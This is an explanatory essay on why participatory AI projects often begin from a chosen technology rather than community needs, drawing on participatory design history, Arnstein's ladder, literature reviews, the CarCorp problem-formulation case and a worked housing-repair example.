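# Technocentric co-design: why participatory AI projects often start from a tool rather than from community needs

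## Participatory design, and what it means to start from a tool

Participatory AI means involving the people an artificial intelligence system will affect in decisions about it, including what it is for, what data it uses, how it looks to users and who supervises it. Tenants might advise on software that a housing office plans to use, or nurses on a program that will plan their shifts. Some organisers hope for a better product, and others think people have a right to a say in things that will govern their lives. Critics object that too many of these projects are technocentric, meaning that the organisers start from a particular technology and then look for problems and people to fit it. By the time participants join, someone has already decided that there will be an AI system, and only its details remain open.

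Much of participatory AI takes its methods from participatory design, a tradition in which the people who will live with a technology share in decisions about it. That tradition began with trade unions rather than with designers who had a product to improve.

### From Norwegian factories to co-design

In the late 1960s, Norwegian engineering works were starting to use numerically controlled machines, which follow programmed instructions instead of being operated by hand. Local union branches asked the Iron and Metal Workers Union what to do about them, but the union did not know either. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) reports that the union resolved at its 1970 congress to counteract systems that treat people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". It then applied for public research money, at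 the suggestion of Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center. The employers' association tried to move the project to an institute it preferred, but the union refused, and work began in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) calls it the first major Norwegian research project that a union conducted without the employers.

Nygaard's team first planned to study the planning and control systems then being introduced in factories. Within months he saw that shop stewards had no use for such studies and might never read them. The steering committee changed the plan, and from then on a "result" meant a national or local union action that gave members more influence over data processing at work. The researchers wrote a textbook, and union branches at four firms used it to investigate their own workplaces. At one factory, as Bødker and Kyng report in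 *Participatory Design that Matters* (2018), the project showed that a new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime, and that its shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look anything up.

Agreements followed, starting in 1974, when a tyre manufacturer and its local union signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. It gave employees a right to take part in the design, introduction and use of data systems. The national union and employers' confederations agreed on a similar framework in 1975, and the Working Environment Act of 1977 extended the right to every enterprise in Norway. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so the large share of credit this history gives the project comes from an insider. In these cases too, management had usually picked the technology first, but the workers investigated it themselves and had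 a union that could bargain over their findings.

The workshop methods that designers now associate with the tradition came mostly from Utopia, a project that the Nordic graphic workers' unions started in 1981 to develop tools that would enhance newspaper workers' skills. Graphic workers laid out pages on mock-ups, with wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer, to work out their requirements by doing the job. The partnership with the company that was to market the system failed, but the methods spread widely. In *Co-operative Design*, a keynote from 2000, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues admitted, "We have become more of designers than of politicians." Bødker and Kyng connect this change to the weakening of the unions, after which the techniques survived but the political aims faded.

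Large American makers of office technology adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve products and save time and money, with no requirement that participants benefit (Birhane, Isaac et al., *Power to the People?*, 2022). Much of this work is now called "co-design", which *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio et al., 2023) describes as a close relative of participatory design that typically lacks its political component and concentrates on particular products. The term has also become prominent in British planning and urban governance over the past two decades, and *Co-design in the street* points out that such participation can be politically useful to those who govern. In AI, one practical consequence, according to *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025), is that participants help to improve existing products but get fewer chances to reshape the premise of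 a system.

Some researchers still work in the older strand. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Aarhus University, argue for applying the Scandinavian principles to AI because they think automating intellectual work raises the questions that factory automation raised fifty years ago.

### Arnstein's ladder

Writers on participatory AI often judge a project by a scale from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how far citizens can determine the outcome. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, which she called non-participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because citizens may speak but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She drew her examples from federal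 programmes for poor neighbourhoods, and several concern a choice that residents never had. In one, residents sign a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year, then find that it only refers them to the same agencies across town. Nobody had asked whether they needed it. In another, surveys showed that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein thought playgrounds might have ranked lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. She also warned that the ladder was a simplification and that reality might have 150 rungs.

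One of Arnstein's cases complicates her ranking because it separates how much power people hold from which questions are open to them. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes. The residents answered that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein counts this as consultation, a low rung on her ladder, even though the residents had changed the programme's purpose.

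### The order of decisions

When people join a project largely determines which decisions are still open to them. For example, the managers of a city housing office with a backlog of repairs might first decide whether to use AI at all or hire more plumbers. If they choose AI, they then decide its purpose, such as predicting which boilers will fail, sorting complaints by urgency, or flagging tenants who complain suspiciously often. Next, they choose the data and the model, perhaps ten years of complaint records and a particular vendor's product. Then somebody designs the interface, including what a tenant sees and whether she can dispute a ranking. Finally, somebody has to oversee the system once it is running, with or without the power to switch it off. Real projects sometimes return to earlier stages, and a failed trial may reopen the question of purpose, but each decision still limits the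 ones after it.

The office can involve tenants at any of these points without letting them change earlier decisions. Tenants who test the complaint form may have great influence over it, but they cannot ask for the plumbers instead.

Delgado and colleagues advise people assessing a participatory project to ask which decisions are open to participants. In methods based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, technical experts often draw up the options and participants rank them. The Data Cards Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets, gives participants clear tasks and predefined roles, but Birhane and colleagues find that it leaves little or no room to negotiate the larger aims of the AI system that will use the data. By contrast, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) proposes a project cycle that begins with "co-framing" and gives communities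 a veto.

*Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 documented projects, and 85 of them list participation in problem formulation, the step in which people turn a practical concern into a task for a model. Only 24 list it in design and 9 in model development. (A project may count under several stages.) These figures are evidence against the claim that participation always comes at the end. They do not show whether the projects started from community needs, since people can help formulate a problem for an AI system after someone else has decided to build one.

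### The word "technocentric"

The word "technocentric" in this sense comes from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and educational theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped create Logo, a programming language for children. In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking* (1987), Papert modelled it on "egocentric", the psychologist Jean Piaget's term for a stage at which a child has difficulty understanding anything independently of the self. Technocentric thinkers centre on a technical object in the same way. In *A Critique of Technocentrism in Thinking About the School of the Future* (1990), which grew out of a 1987 talk, Papert said that he had coined "technocentrism" and defined it as "the fallacy of referring all questions to the technology". Environmental writers had already used the word to mean confidence that technology can manage nature.

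Papert objected to the question "does Logo work?" A magazine had reported that children who learned Logo showed no benefit on two planning tasks. He replied that this was like asking whether wood produces good houses, when the answer depends on the carpenters. He preferred the example of a science class in New York whose teacher challenged the pupils to build anything that could measure time. Some used running sand, some made pendulums and some wrote Logo programs, so the computer was one more material. Papert was enthusiastic about computers in schools, and calling a project technocentric in his sense does not mean that it should have done without the technology.

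Papert used "technocentric" to criticise a way of explaining and evaluating. Here, it describes a co-design project whose organisers fixed on a technology before choosing the problem and the participants. Papert treated technocentric language as only a symptom and held that one had to examine the argument behind it. The same caution applies to co-design, because a project that advertises the co-design of a chatbot may have begun with people who asked for a chatbot.

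### Three neighbouring complaints

Critics of participatory AI make several other complaints that are easy to confuse with this one. To tell them apart, it helps to start with the distinction that *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) draws between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work means supplying and correcting data, often without pay or acknowledgement. Crowd workers labelled the millions of images in ImageNet, a dataset that laid the foundations of modern image recognition, and web users do similar work when they classify photographs to prove that they are human. Consultation means short projects in which designers ask for people's views at some stage. Justice means long partnerships that address the structural causes of harm, which Sloane, Moss and colleagues doubt a company can manage with a commercial product.

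The complaint about data work concerns consent, pay and recognition. A company could fix all three without changing who chooses the system.

Tokenism concerns power, and a project can avoid it while still being technocentric. For example, residents might have a binding vote on every feature of a chatbot but no way to choose something other than a chatbot.

Late involvement is the problem most similar to starting from a tool, and the two often occur together. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports from the literature that engagement typically begins after organisers have set objectives and constraints. But whether involvement is late depends on when the project is taken to start. Organisers may invite people on the first day of a project when its brief already names the tool. The brief is the statement of what the project is to do and what participants may change.

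### The critique at full strength

The argument is that the decision to build an AI system for a certain purpose affects what people get more than any later decision. If organisers make that decision alone, participants can improve the system but cannot replace it with something they need more. The organisers can still present the finished system as one the community helped shape. Participation may then leave people worse off than exclusion would have, because it lends their authority to a choice they did not make.

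Sloane and colleagues call this kind of abuse "participation washing" and find precedents in international development, where agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. They also expect it for commercial reasons, because firms want to sell one product in many places and consultation is expensive. A firm may therefore pay for consultation early in development and then expect the product to spread without further cost. Birhane and colleagues warn of projects that co-opt participants' voices "to achieve predetermined aims", and give the early example of British colonial administrators, who ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from it. They also point out that people can still use a system built on better datasets to harm others. For example, a computer vision system that authorities use to target refugees does the refugees net harm, however well it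 performs.

Both papers argue from history and selected cases, and neither measures how often any of this happens. The claim that the first decision matters most is plausible but not always true. For someone wrongly accused by a fraud detection system, the right to a human review may matter more than anything in the original brief. The claim that participation can be worse than exclusion is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without participation. People might have organised against the system, or they might have received the same system with more faults.

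Two efforts to collect data from under-represented groups show what difference a project's starting point can make. After critics showed that unbalanced image datasets produce biased systems, Google sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of minority groups, who received a nominal reward for signing a consent form. The company was already committed to this kind of technology and needed faces for it. The people who posed had little power over the terms, as Sloane and colleagues observe of such schemes. In New Zealand in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build a spell-checker or a speech recogniser. According to Birhane and colleagues, the concern was who would shape the future of the language. The community therefore kept the recordings from companies and insisted that Māori build any tool made with them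 and that it directly benefit Māori.

The distinction between starting from a tool and starting from community needs is not always clear. Masakhane, an online community of over 400 participants in more than 20 countries, also began with a technology, since it set out to build machine translation for African languages, but speakers of those languages had chosen the technology themselves.

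## How often the tool is already chosen

Nobody has directly measured how often the organisers of participatory AI projects choose a tool before anyone else joins. The nearest evidence comes from reviews, in which researchers collect published papers or documented projects and record who took part, at what stage, and what they could change. The most detailed review suggests that participants often affect how a system looks but seldom what it is for. Some later reviews seem to contradict this, because the reviewers found people joining at the very start. None of the reviews is good evidence on whether participants could have turned AI down, because of how the reviewers chose their samples.

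### Eighty papers and what they left open

The 2023 survey by Delgado and colleagues reviews participatory AI projects in detail. To compare projects, they built a framework from nine traditions of participation, including participatory design and social choice theory. The framework covers why the organisers want participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and in what form. The answer to each question falls into one of four modes. Organisers may consult people, for instance by having them rank policies, or include them in discussing options that somebody else has drawn up. They may also collaborate with people, who then create candidate designs themselves. In the fourth mode, participants own the process, so they help set its rules as well as decide its result. The framework is descriptive, and Delgado and colleagues do not claim that participants should own every project.

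The researchers then searched computing and AI conferences for papers that combined terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" with terms for AI. A paper qualified if it described using participatory techniques to design an AI system. Papers that only called for participation, or only criticised it, did not qualify. This left 80 papers in fields such as education, healthcare, public services and content moderation. Two of the researchers coded the papers and settled disagreements by discussion.

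All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, for example how the system explained its outputs. In 8 projects, people had a say in the model, such as its features, its objective, or its threshold for classifying cases. Organisers involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose in 8 projects, not necessarily the same ones, but none of the 80 let people rule out AI.

The figure for scope and purpose comes from the question about why organisers wanted participation, so it measures what they intended. Participants may have changed the purpose in fewer projects than the figure suggests.

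Most projects had only brief contact with participants. In 68 of the 80 projects, organisers used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to learn people's preferences or values, but in 57 of those they did so only once. Only 18 papers describe meeting the same people again, and only 3 projects involved community members from beginning to end. Project leads picked the participants in 74 projects, often by guessing at a person's background or asking whoever was easy to reach. Organisers did not discuss with participants early on how the participation should work in any of the projects.

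The number of meetings with a community does not establish whether the tool came first. One well-timed meeting could settle a project's purpose, and repeated contact can occur in a project centred on a tool. In one example from Delgado and colleagues, researchers interviewed people, brainstormed with them and checked the final ideas with the community, but the project was about designing social robots. Several of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed did confirm that organisations had limited what they could put to participants, often leaving only the question of how to deploy AI.

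### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Three newer reviews also cover participatory AI in general, but they select their material in very different ways. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, reviewed research on human-computer interaction (HCI) that connects participatory AI with social justice. They found 202 articles from 2019 to mid-2025 and narrowed these to 26. *Voices in the Loop*, the map of 131 projects, draws on project websites and public registers as well as papers. It includes only projects with a documented way for affected people or front-line staff to influence decisions, so ordinary user testing did not count. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 projects recruited their participants. They wanted variety, so they added projects until new ones stopped showing new kinds of recruitment, and they included data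 work such as the labelling of ImageNet.

Another three reviews concern health. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim et al., 2026) covers 37 studies of software that helps clinicians diagnose and treat patients. The participants were mainly clinical staff, most often physicians. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada et al., 2026) covers 40 studies that involved patients, carers or members of the public. Only 2 explicitly used AI methods, and 35 concerned ordinary digital tools such as phone apps and telehealth, so the review is weak evidence about AI. *Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology* (Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati et al., 2026) covers 15 studies of products such as companion robots and fall detectors.

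The table gives the stages at which people took part. In several of the reviews, one project can count under more than one stage.

| Review | Sample | Where people took part | Was the purpose open to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 papers | Interface 80, model 8 | Organisers intended this in 8 projects |
| Lupetti and colleagues | 26 papers | Problem definition 18, deployment and monitoring 4, all stages 4 | No count |
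| *Voices in the Loop* | 131 projects | Problem formulation 85, governance 72, evaluation 57, data collection 37, deployment 33, design 24, model training 16, model development 9 | No count |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 projects | All stages 11, deployment and monitoring 11, datasets 10, problem formulation 8, model 5 | No count |
| Rambach and colleagues | 37 studies | Mostly design and evaluation | Seldom, but no count |
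| Dantas and colleagues | 40 studies | Design and early development 32, implementation 10, governance and later monitoring 0 | No count |
| Dharmansyah and colleagues | 15 studies | Mostly the first and last phases of design | No count |

Only Delgado and colleagues counted the projects that let participants help shape a system's purpose. The other reviews address that question indirectly, and Rambach and colleagues come closest to answering it. In 6 of their 37 studies, clinicians helped identify the variables for training the model, but developers mostly chose the model and algorithm. Rambach and colleagues argue that involvement in the later stages concerns components that are "already specified" and leaves little room to influence a system's overall goals. In several studies, however, clinicians exposed mismatches between the developers' technical assumptions and clinical reasoning, which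 led developers to revise the system's logic or interface.

Kim and colleagues also report who approached whom. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 of the 37 projects and participants in only 5. In another 4, there was no clear line between researchers and participants. This is a rough guide to who had the idea, since a researcher may recruit people for a project that a community requested. But if most projects had begun with a community looking for help, participants would probably have made the first approach more often.

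### Joining early, after someone has chosen the tool

Lupetti and colleagues and *Voices in the Loop* seem to contradict Delgado and colleagues if we compare only the stages at which people took part. Most of the papers and projects they cover involve people in defining the problem, when one would expect a system's purpose to still be open. Part of the difference is probably real, because Lupetti and colleagues searched for papers about justice, whose authors are likely to care about what a system is for, and the entry rule for *Voices in the Loop* excluded many of the weaker projects.

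The reviews also differ in that Lupetti and colleagues recorded when people took part, while Delgado and colleagues recorded what people could change. Suppose the housing office's tenants were ranking complaints for software the office had already chosen. A reviewer who records only the stage would enter "problem formulation", and would enter the same thing if the tenants could choose more plumbers instead of software.

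Both kinds of project appear among the 18 papers on problem definition. One paper uses the difficulties women in the Global South have with public transport to inform the design of self-driving vehicles. In another, researchers invited artists to imagine an AI tool for their creative work. The technology was already part of the question in both cases, although there was no finished product. A third paper describes San Diego residents who organised to demand a role in the design and oversight of urban technologies, including smart streetlights. Lupetti and colleagues single it out because they think working with an organised group leaves room for people to contest or refuse a system.

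Some of the 18 papers do not report a project with participants. Lupetti and colleagues labelled each paper by the stage at which participation happens "or should unfold", so a theoretical paper could be labelled with the stage it recommends. Their lists class 5 of the 18 as works of theory or method, including a philosophical argument about algorithmic bias. All 4 papers labelled as covering every stage are also works of theory or method, including the critique by Sloane and colleagues. After a joint trial on a few papers, the three reviewers each coded a third of the collection, so most labels depend mainly on one person's reading. The figure of 18 in 26 is better evidence of where justice-minded researchers focus than of how many communities defined their own problem.

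In the health reviews, even "early" involvement can come after the decision to make a tool. Dantas and colleagues place 32 of their 40 studies in design and early development, but this stage covers identifying requirements, creating content and testing usability. People can test usability only after somebody has decided to make a tool. Most of these studies concern ordinary digital tools, so the habit of inviting people to help specify a product is evidently not limited to AI.

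Dharmansyah and colleagues reviewed projects that used design thinking or an equivalent method. Design thinking has five phases, in which designers empathise by learning about people's lives, define the problem, generate ideas, build a prototype and test it. Older people took part mostly in the first and last phases, describing their lives and trying the device. They had less part in deciding which of their difficulties the device would address. The quality of their involvement also varied widely, from token consultation to what Dharmansyah and colleagues consider genuine co-design.

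### How much "none of 80" proves

Delgado and colleagues explain that no project let people rule out AI "since these projects were defined as 'AI projects' in the first place". This is the strongest figure for the critique, but also the most open to objection, because it follows from how the projects were defined. The selection rule has a similar effect, since a paper had to describe the design of an AI system to qualify. If residents and researchers started from a need, considered AI and then decided to hire a caseworker, their paper would not qualify, and the search terms might not find it either.

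In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 80 assume AI from the start and 20 let participants choose the tool. In 15 of those 20, participants choose something other than AI, so a survey of AI projects would miss those 15. It would find 85 projects, 5 of which had offered a choice, and would put the share that offered a choice at about 6% when the true figure is 20%.

The selection rule does not fully explain the zero, because people who are free to reject AI sometimes accept it, and those 5 projects would still qualify. The 80 papers are not a random sample of AI projects. If they were, finding no such case would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% of AI projects offer the choice. Delgado and colleagues give a definition as their reason, so it is unclear whether they looked for projects in which people had considered AI and agreed to it.

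The figure of 8 in 80 for scope and purpose is more reliable. The selection rule would not exclude an AI project that let participants decide what the system should do, so the low number reflects the projects themselves or how researchers write them up.

Most of the later reviewers had similar rules. Lupetti and colleagues dropped articles that did not relate to AI systems, *Voices in the Loop* required an AI-enabled system or workflow, and Dharmansyah and colleagues excluded technology without AI. Rambach and colleagues rejected 27 studies after reading them in full, 7 of them because they had no AI component. Those 7 may have concerned conventional software from the beginning, so they should not be counted as groups that turned AI down. The cancer review is a partial exception, because Dantas and colleagues accepted digital tools of any kind, but they would still have excluded a hospital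 that responded to its patients' needs by hiring another nurse.

### Projects that nobody writes up

Reviewers who search academic venues will miss much of what community groups do, because these groups have less reason than academics to publish papers. Lupetti and colleagues acknowledge that community-led organisations and activists do much relevant work that never reaches these venues. Delgado and colleagues say they may also have missed projects in journals and in reports from policy institutes.

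The sources a reviewer searches seem to affect how much community leadership the review finds. *Voices in the Loop*, which draws on many websites, classes 39 of its 131 projects as community-led, more than any other type. Delgado and colleagues found only 3 projects in 80 that kept community members involved throughout. The choice of sources may not explain the whole gap, because the two measures differ and the stricter entry rule for *Voices in the Loop* favours strong participation. *Voices in the Loop* also has gaps in coverage. Its author searched mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 projects.

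Failed and refused projects are even harder to find. Kim and colleagues observe that researchers usually document the recruitment that worked. One researcher told them about a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profit organisations without starting a single collaboration. Those organisations may have been too busy, distrusted the university or had no use for AI, but no paper records their reasons. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had made for non-profit partners were no longer in use.

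*Voices in the Loop* has a similar gap. It labels projects as active, completed, published, pilot, funded or legacy, but has no label for a project that participants rejected. It gives an end year for only 29 projects. The author warns readers not to treat any of its counts as estimates of how common a practice is.

Published papers could also overstate how much influence participants usually have. A company that runs one focus group on a nearly finished product has little reason to publish a paper about it, and researchers who call their work participatory have reason to emphasise the influence they gave people. But papers often describe projects selectively, so Rambach and colleagues recorded unmentioned activities as "not reported" instead of absent. For the same reason, the 8 projects in Delgado and colleagues' survey may not be the only ones in which organisers discussed the purpose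 with participants.

The evidence suggests that, among accounts published up to 2023 of AI systems designed with participants, about one in ten describes an attempt to let those participants shape the system's purpose. Nobody knows the proportion among all projects that might have used AI, and it can't be worked out from the existing reviews.

### A better sample

To find out how often the tool is already chosen, researchers would have to select their cases before anyone had selected a technology. They could take every problem that tenants' associations bring to a city council in one year, or every application to a fund that specifies a problem but not how to solve it. A fund for AI projects would not work, because its applicants have already chosen AI. The researchers would then follow every case to its end, including those that people abandon or solve without software.

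To find out how often the tool is already chosen, researchers would record for each case who first proposed a tool, which alternatives had funding, when affected people joined and what those people could change. They would also compare the first brief with the result. A brief that changed after a meeting with residents is better evidence of influence than the date of the meeting. Participants would need to give their own account, because most of the evidence now comes from organisers. Kim and colleagues, who interviewed only researchers, recommend that later studies include community groups.

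The share of cases in which people had a realistic alternative to AI, whatever they then chose, is a more useful measure than the number of cases that ended without AI, because people with a free choice may well want an AI system.

Such a study would take years, but researchers could start with public records, which would take less effort. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms they use. Researchers could compare a register with the same city's budget proposals and council minutes to find systems officials considered but dropped. They could then ask who had a say in each decision. Project teams could help by recording the refusals and unanswered invitations they now leave out of their papers, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

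## How a community's need becomes a task for a model

Tenants who complain about damp walls want dry walls, but a machine learning model produces predictions, rankings or text. Turning their complaint into a task for a model is called problem formulation, and it has roughly five steps.

The process starts with a community's concern, such as damp. The team picks something measurable to stand in for that concern, called a proxy in data science, and finds data on it. It then defines a task for the model, such as prediction or sorting, and chooses a score to measure how well the model does it. In practice, teams go back and forth between these steps, and they often choose the proxy to suit the data they have. Each step leaves out part of the original concern, and people who join the project late see only what remains.

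### From good leads to credit scores

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) follow one such project inside an American company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people who needed a car loan but had poor credit, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

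At first the staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, and others on whether the dealer stocked the car the applicant wanted. They settled on whether a particular dealer was likely to finance the applicant, so the task became matching applicants to dealers. They needed records of dealers' past decisions to do this, but few dealers shared them.

The team turned to credit scores instead, because dealers relied heavily on them. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without the applicants' consent. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, from several suppliers who drew the ranges differently. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved an applicant's chances, so the team reduced the task to sorting people into those above and below 500. But many applicants had a range of 476 to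 525, which straddles the line, and the models separated them little better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The team decided against buying better data because it could not tell whether the data would be useful before paying for it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

By then the credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the applicant's chance of a loan, which stood in for the lead's quality. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. It left out the differences between dealers and most of the applicants' circumstances. Explaining why the project had failed, a business analyst said that people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for thousands, such as divorce or gambling, that the data could not capture. He described the failure as the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart and did not mention the original aim of finding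 good leads.

The choice of task would have mattered to the applicants. Matching would have given most of them a chance with some dealer, but it would also have followed the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. A cutoff at 500 would have shut out everyone below it, even people whom dealers used to finance, but it might have led dealers to consider applicants they had previously overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. The staff did not debate the question, and chose mainly according to cost, business requirements and the data they had.

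This case is one project in one firm. Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible, though they saw similar dynamics in several other projects. They describe no applicants taking part, so the case cannot show what participants would have changed. It does suggest that an applicant who was first consulted on the final model could have questioned the cutoff of 500, but would have needed the project's history to ask why the model concerned credit scores at all.

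The case also complicates the idea that technical staff impose a tool on everyone else, because business analysts, not data scientists, came up with the line at 500. Passi and Barocas find a similar puzzle in American universities that split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four discounts for wealthier ones, who then pay the rest of their fees. A university can gain $240,000 over four years this way. One writer they cite blames the goal, because a university could have used the same methods to find the most diverse intake that would reach a given graduation rate. Another thinks that data mining itself encourages such schemes. Passi and Barocas reply that both writers neglect the work between setting the goal and mining the data, when people decide what a good student is and how to measure one.

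### A perfect model and a growing backlog

CarCorp's model did not work, but even a model that does its task perfectly can leave the need unmet. In an invented example, a landlord receives 30 reports of damp a month from tenants, but its repair crew can treat only 20 homes a month. The tenants complain that nobody comes. The landlord decides to have a model sort the reports by urgency and invites tenants to help design it.

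| Step | The landlord's choice | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Homes are damp and repairs do not come | Nothing yet |
| Stand-in | The severity of the damp in each report | How long people wait, and how many repairs the crew can make |
| Data | Old reports, with surveyors' ratings of severity | Tenants who never reported damp or have given up |
| Task | Rank the reports from most to least severe | Every response except changing the order |
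| Score | Agreement with the surveyors' ranking | Whether anyone repairs the home |

Without the model, the crew treats homes in the order they were reported. The backlog grows by 10 homes a month and reaches 120 after a year. A tenant who reports damp at that point waits six months, because the crew repairs 20 homes a month and 120 are ahead of hers.

Suppose that the model ranks every report correctly, and that 10 of the 30 reports each month are severe. The crew treats the severe cases within the month, which leaves 10 visits for the other 20 reports. The backlog still grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year. A tenant who reports milder damp then has 120 homes ahead of her, and the crew visits only 10 such homes a month, so she waits a year instead of six months.

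Sorting the reports does some good, since about 40 of the 120 homes in the backlog would have had severe damp under the old system, and now none do. A landlord who cannot hire anyone should probably sort them. But the tenants needed more repairs, and the model only changed their order. It scores 100% in both the first month and the twelfth, while the backlog grows from 10 homes to 120. If mild damp gets worse while people wait, severe cases may eventually exceed 20 a month, and then they will have to queue too. A second crew that could treat 10 homes a month would stop the backlog growing without any model.

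With different numbers, the model might be the right solution. If 10 of the 30 reports were duplicates and the crew wasted a visit on each, a model that detected duplicates would cut demand to 20 and stop the backlog from growing. It is therefore worth asking, before anyone builds anything, whether a perfect model would meet the need. Tenants can check the answer themselves with simple arithmetic and the landlord's repair figures.

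### The solutionism trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps for researchers who try to make machine learning fair. One is the "solutionism trap", the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology.

They take the term from Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, whose 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* is subtitled "Technology, Solutionism, and the Urge to Fix Problems That Don't Exist". They also connect it to the "law of the instrument" from a 1964 book by the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. This law is better known as the saying that everything looks like a nail to someone with a hammer. The damp sorter fits Kaplan's law better than Morozov's subtitle, because the damp is a real problem and the landlord chose the wrong tool for it.

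According to Selbst and colleagues, computer scientists fall into the trap because they start with a model and work outwards, adding more of the social setting. This may improve the model, but it never prompts them to ask whether they should build it. Their training also teaches them to value reusable code. The same method for sorting cases into two classes can be applied to loan defaults, repeat offenders and bad employees, so these problems come to look the same.

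Selbst and colleagues write that starting from technology may be wrong when people disagree about what fairness means or keep changing their minds, or when the setting is too complicated to model. The damp sorter fits neither case, since everyone in the example agrees on what severe damp is and the model is perfect. But comparing the tool with policies that would make it unnecessary, which they also recommend, would reveal the error. For example, American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. Selbst and colleagues argue that before building another score, researchers should consider alternatives such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default. They suggest working through the five traps in reverse order, so that researchers first ask whether to build.

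They also explain how a team can fall into such a trap and believe it has succeeded. The sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker described "closure by redefinition", in which people redefine a problem so that their existing solution solves it. The landlord would be doing this if it announced that it now prioritises damp cases with perfect accuracy. Selbst and colleagues argue from theory and examples, so their paper offers evidence of how the mistake happens but doesn't measure how often.

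### Scripts, configured users and passage points

Pinch and Bijker worked in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Long before participatory AI existed, other STS researchers described how designers fit people to a technology.

In her chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich uses "script" for the assumptions about users and their surroundings that designers build into an object. She compares these assumptions to a film script, which sets out the roles and the space for the action. Her main example is a solar lighting kit for poor countries. A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources and help French solar cell manufacturers find a market. Informants had assured the agency that all such countries needed lighting.

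When Akrich visited users in Africa, she found that the lighting kit's wires had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, so people could not adapt it to their rooms. Shops outside the capital did not sell the right batteries or tubes. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and came only twice a year himself. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. Akrich writes that the kit suited only "a docile user". The designers had a reason for each of these decisions, mostly to stop people from damaging the kit. They had to satisfy the agency donating the kits and the government receiving them, neither of which would use them.

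An app for reporting damp has a script too. It may assume that the tenant owns a smartphone, can take a clear photograph of mould and is reporting the problem for the first time. A tenant who has already complained three times may find nowhere to mention it. On Akrich's account, such assumptions remain in the object after its makers have left and are hard to notice in a meeting. She did not see the importance of the plugs until she watched people use the kits. People trying a prototype in a workshop could easily miss assumptions that they would notice over a month of use.

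Users can also depart from the use that designers planned. In French Polynesia, a control device cut off the current from a solar panel whenever the battery ran low. Users kept calling the electrician in the evening because their television had gone off, until he fitted a fuse that let them bypass the device.

The British sociologist Steve Woolgar spent eighteen months as a project manager's assistant in a firm that made microcomputers, mainly for education, studying what happens before a product reaches its users. In his chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991), he argues that the firm was "configuring the user", meaning that it was deciding who the user was and setting limits on what she was likely to do. Departments competed to speak for users, often by citing stories, such as one about a school that was too scared to unpack its computer for four months. Some staff saw little point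 in asking users what they wanted, since users knew only what was already available and the company thought it had a better view of the future.

People tried the new computer only when it was nearly finished, because the testers wanted it in a proper case, as a customer would see it. When one person had trouble with a diagram in the manual, a technical writer redrew it. The testers never wrote up the results in a final form for the designers.

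A workshop in which tenants rate the damp sorter's rankings would configure them in the same way, by treating people with damp homes as users of a sorter. Woolgar's account thus makes clearer than Akrich's that asking people for their opinions can itself assign them a role. The firm's view of users had some basis, though, since the mothers in Arnstein's example who ranked playgrounds first did not know what else was possible either. Arnstein concluded that people should be told their options, while the firm chose to decide for them.

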